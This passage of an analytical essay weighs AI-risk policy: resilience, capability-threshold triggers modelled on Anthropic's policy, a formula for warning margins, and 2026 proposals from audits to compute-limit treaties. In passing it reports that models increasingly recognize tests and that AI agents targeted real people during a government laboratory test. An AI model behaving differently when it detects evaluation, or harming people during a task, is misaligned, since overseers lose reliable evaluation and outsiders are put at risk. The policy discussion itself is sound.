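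They therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty by gathering better evidence, and to build resilience, so that any one failure is less likely to do great damage and is easier to recover from. Offline backups of important data, for example, are useful against a rogue AI, a criminal or a flood. They refuse to plan for a superintelligence, an idea they consider incoherent as usually described. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but it would have been "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* takes the same position, arguing that the unknowns multiply the further ahead anyone forecasts.

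The comparison depends heavily on how quickly AI develops. James Watt's steam engine went into commercial use in 1776, and Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, so people who ignored electricity in 1776 had a century to change their minds. If the equivalent gap for AI is ten years, people who ignore AI now will have hardly any time to change their minds after the need becomes clear. Narayanan and Kapoor say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff. Their case for doing nothing beyond resilience therefore depends on a timeline forecast, although their case for resilience itself does not.

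They also say their essay describes what they consider the median outcome. That suits a reader who wants to know what will probably happen, but precautions are for outcomes in the tail. They expect the risks to come mainly from deployment, whereas the agents that targeted real people in July 2026 did so during a government laboratory's test.

There is still a serious argument against going further than backups. If AI is a normal technology, measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse, for instance by concentrating AI in a few hands, a drawback that backups don't have.

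### How a trigger works

A government or company that is unsure whether it will ever need an expensive precaution can decide now what would make it necessary. A trigger is an observable event or test result, named in advance, that brings a precaution into force. Anthropic's policy of 2023 is an early example. For biological weapons it worked roughly like this:

1. The company named a dangerous capability, which was significantly helping someone with basic technical training to make such a weapon.
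2. It tested new models for that capability. In one kind of test, some volunteers plan the work with the model's help and others with only the internet, and experts mark both sets of plans.
3. It set a threshold, with a margin below it to allow for error.
4. If a model reached the threshold, or testers could not rule this out, the company had to add filters against dangerous answers and protect the model better from thieves.

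In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because testers could not rule out that it had the capabilities that called for them. No one had needed to predict when a model would develop them. If the tests had always ruled those capabilities out, the company would have paid for little more than the tests. This is more or less the agreed alarm that a reader of Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay had hoped for.

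The margin below the threshold has to be large when progress is fast. Suppose that a capability doubles every *d* months, the company tests every *m* months, and the safeguards take *s* months to build. To have them ready in time, it should start building at

warning level = danger level × 2^(−(*m* + *s*)/*d*)

With *d* at 3.6 and both *m* and *s* at six, the warning level is about a tenth of the danger level, so a company that sets its warning at half the danger level will be too late. The formula uses the current speed of progress, which people can measure, and does not need the date when the dangerous machine will arrive.

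Staging precautions fails if progress isn't smooth, because a new training method might take a model from a twentieth of the danger level to well past it between two tests. Tests can also miss capabilities a model already has, either because the testers didn't find the right way to ask or because the model recognized the test. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a trigger has been met, as METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's early warning for automated research showed.

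Companies can also move the threshold. A few days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by some of the company's own employees. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause would achieve little while others carried on. That may be true, but every signatory of the Hague declaration could have made the same argument about bombs. The pressure to revise a threshold is greatest when a valuable product is about to cross it. A trigger is therefore more useful if someone without a stake in the product runs the test and only a slow, public procedure can change the rule.

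### The proposals of 2026

By the end of 2026, there were serious proposals at almost every level of cost. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Proposal | What it would take to undo | Does it need a timeline forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams, reporting and outside audits | A company's decision | No |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | An agency's decision, though the lost weeks don't come back | No, only the speed of progress |
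| Government power to block training of models past a capability threshold | A new law and the closing of an agency | No |
| An immediate pause, followed by a deal with China | Restarting research, perhaps from behind | Yes |
| A treaty banning superintelligence | Agreement among many governments | Not for the ban, but for the limits that enforce it |

The first row is close to what American companies have already accepted. On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Audits are worth having whether superintelligence is five years away or impossible, because they also catch ordinary negligence. But the companies can stop whenever they like. VandeHei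 and Allen write that eleven weeks of public appeals for regulation had led to no new laws and no real enforcement.

Amodei's November plan would make much of this compulsory and add the next two rows. The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Because the wait begins only once a stronger model exists, Amodei and Brooks could both accept it even if their forecasts for human-level AI differed by two centuries.

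A short wait may not gain much time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, from a model that assumes rapid progress. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If models reach a dangerous level after six more generations, as he supposes, six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

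Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training when a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. Lifland supports that power but prefers to limit the computing that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge safety, although the number of chips is a weaker measure of danger. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders asked for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people but, according to Parekh, did not name anyone to enforce those limits.

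Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland wants one as soon as possible because he doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align a superintelligence within a year or two. He thinks a pause would gain time and show China that America is serious about a joint slowdown. This proposal does depend on a timeline forecast. If dangerous machines are close, a pause could prevent a disaster. If Brooks is right, a pause would delay useful work for years and teach researchers little about machines that nobody yet knows how to build.

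Others want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The Future of Life Institute called for this in an October 2025 statement, with Bengio and Hinton among the first to sign. Despite a common objection, governments can ban something that doesn't exist yet. Many countries forbid cloning people, although as far as anyone knows no person has been cloned. But those laws work because they prohibit an act that a doctor or a judge can recognize, such as implanting a cloned embryo in a womb. Superintelligence is a result, and an inspector can't tell by looking at a training run whether it will produce one.

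People who draft such treaties therefore ban something they can measure. A draft that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. By the usual estimates, training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twenty times that many, and people have used models of its size for years without catastrophe. The draft sets the limit low because better methods keep reducing the computing that a given capability requires, but the treaty would therefore forbid many harmless machines in order to stop a dangerous one. If superintelligence is fifty years away, a ban on superintelligence alone would have no effect until then, because nobody could break it, whereas the limit on computing would deprive people of whatever the other machines could have done in those fifty years.
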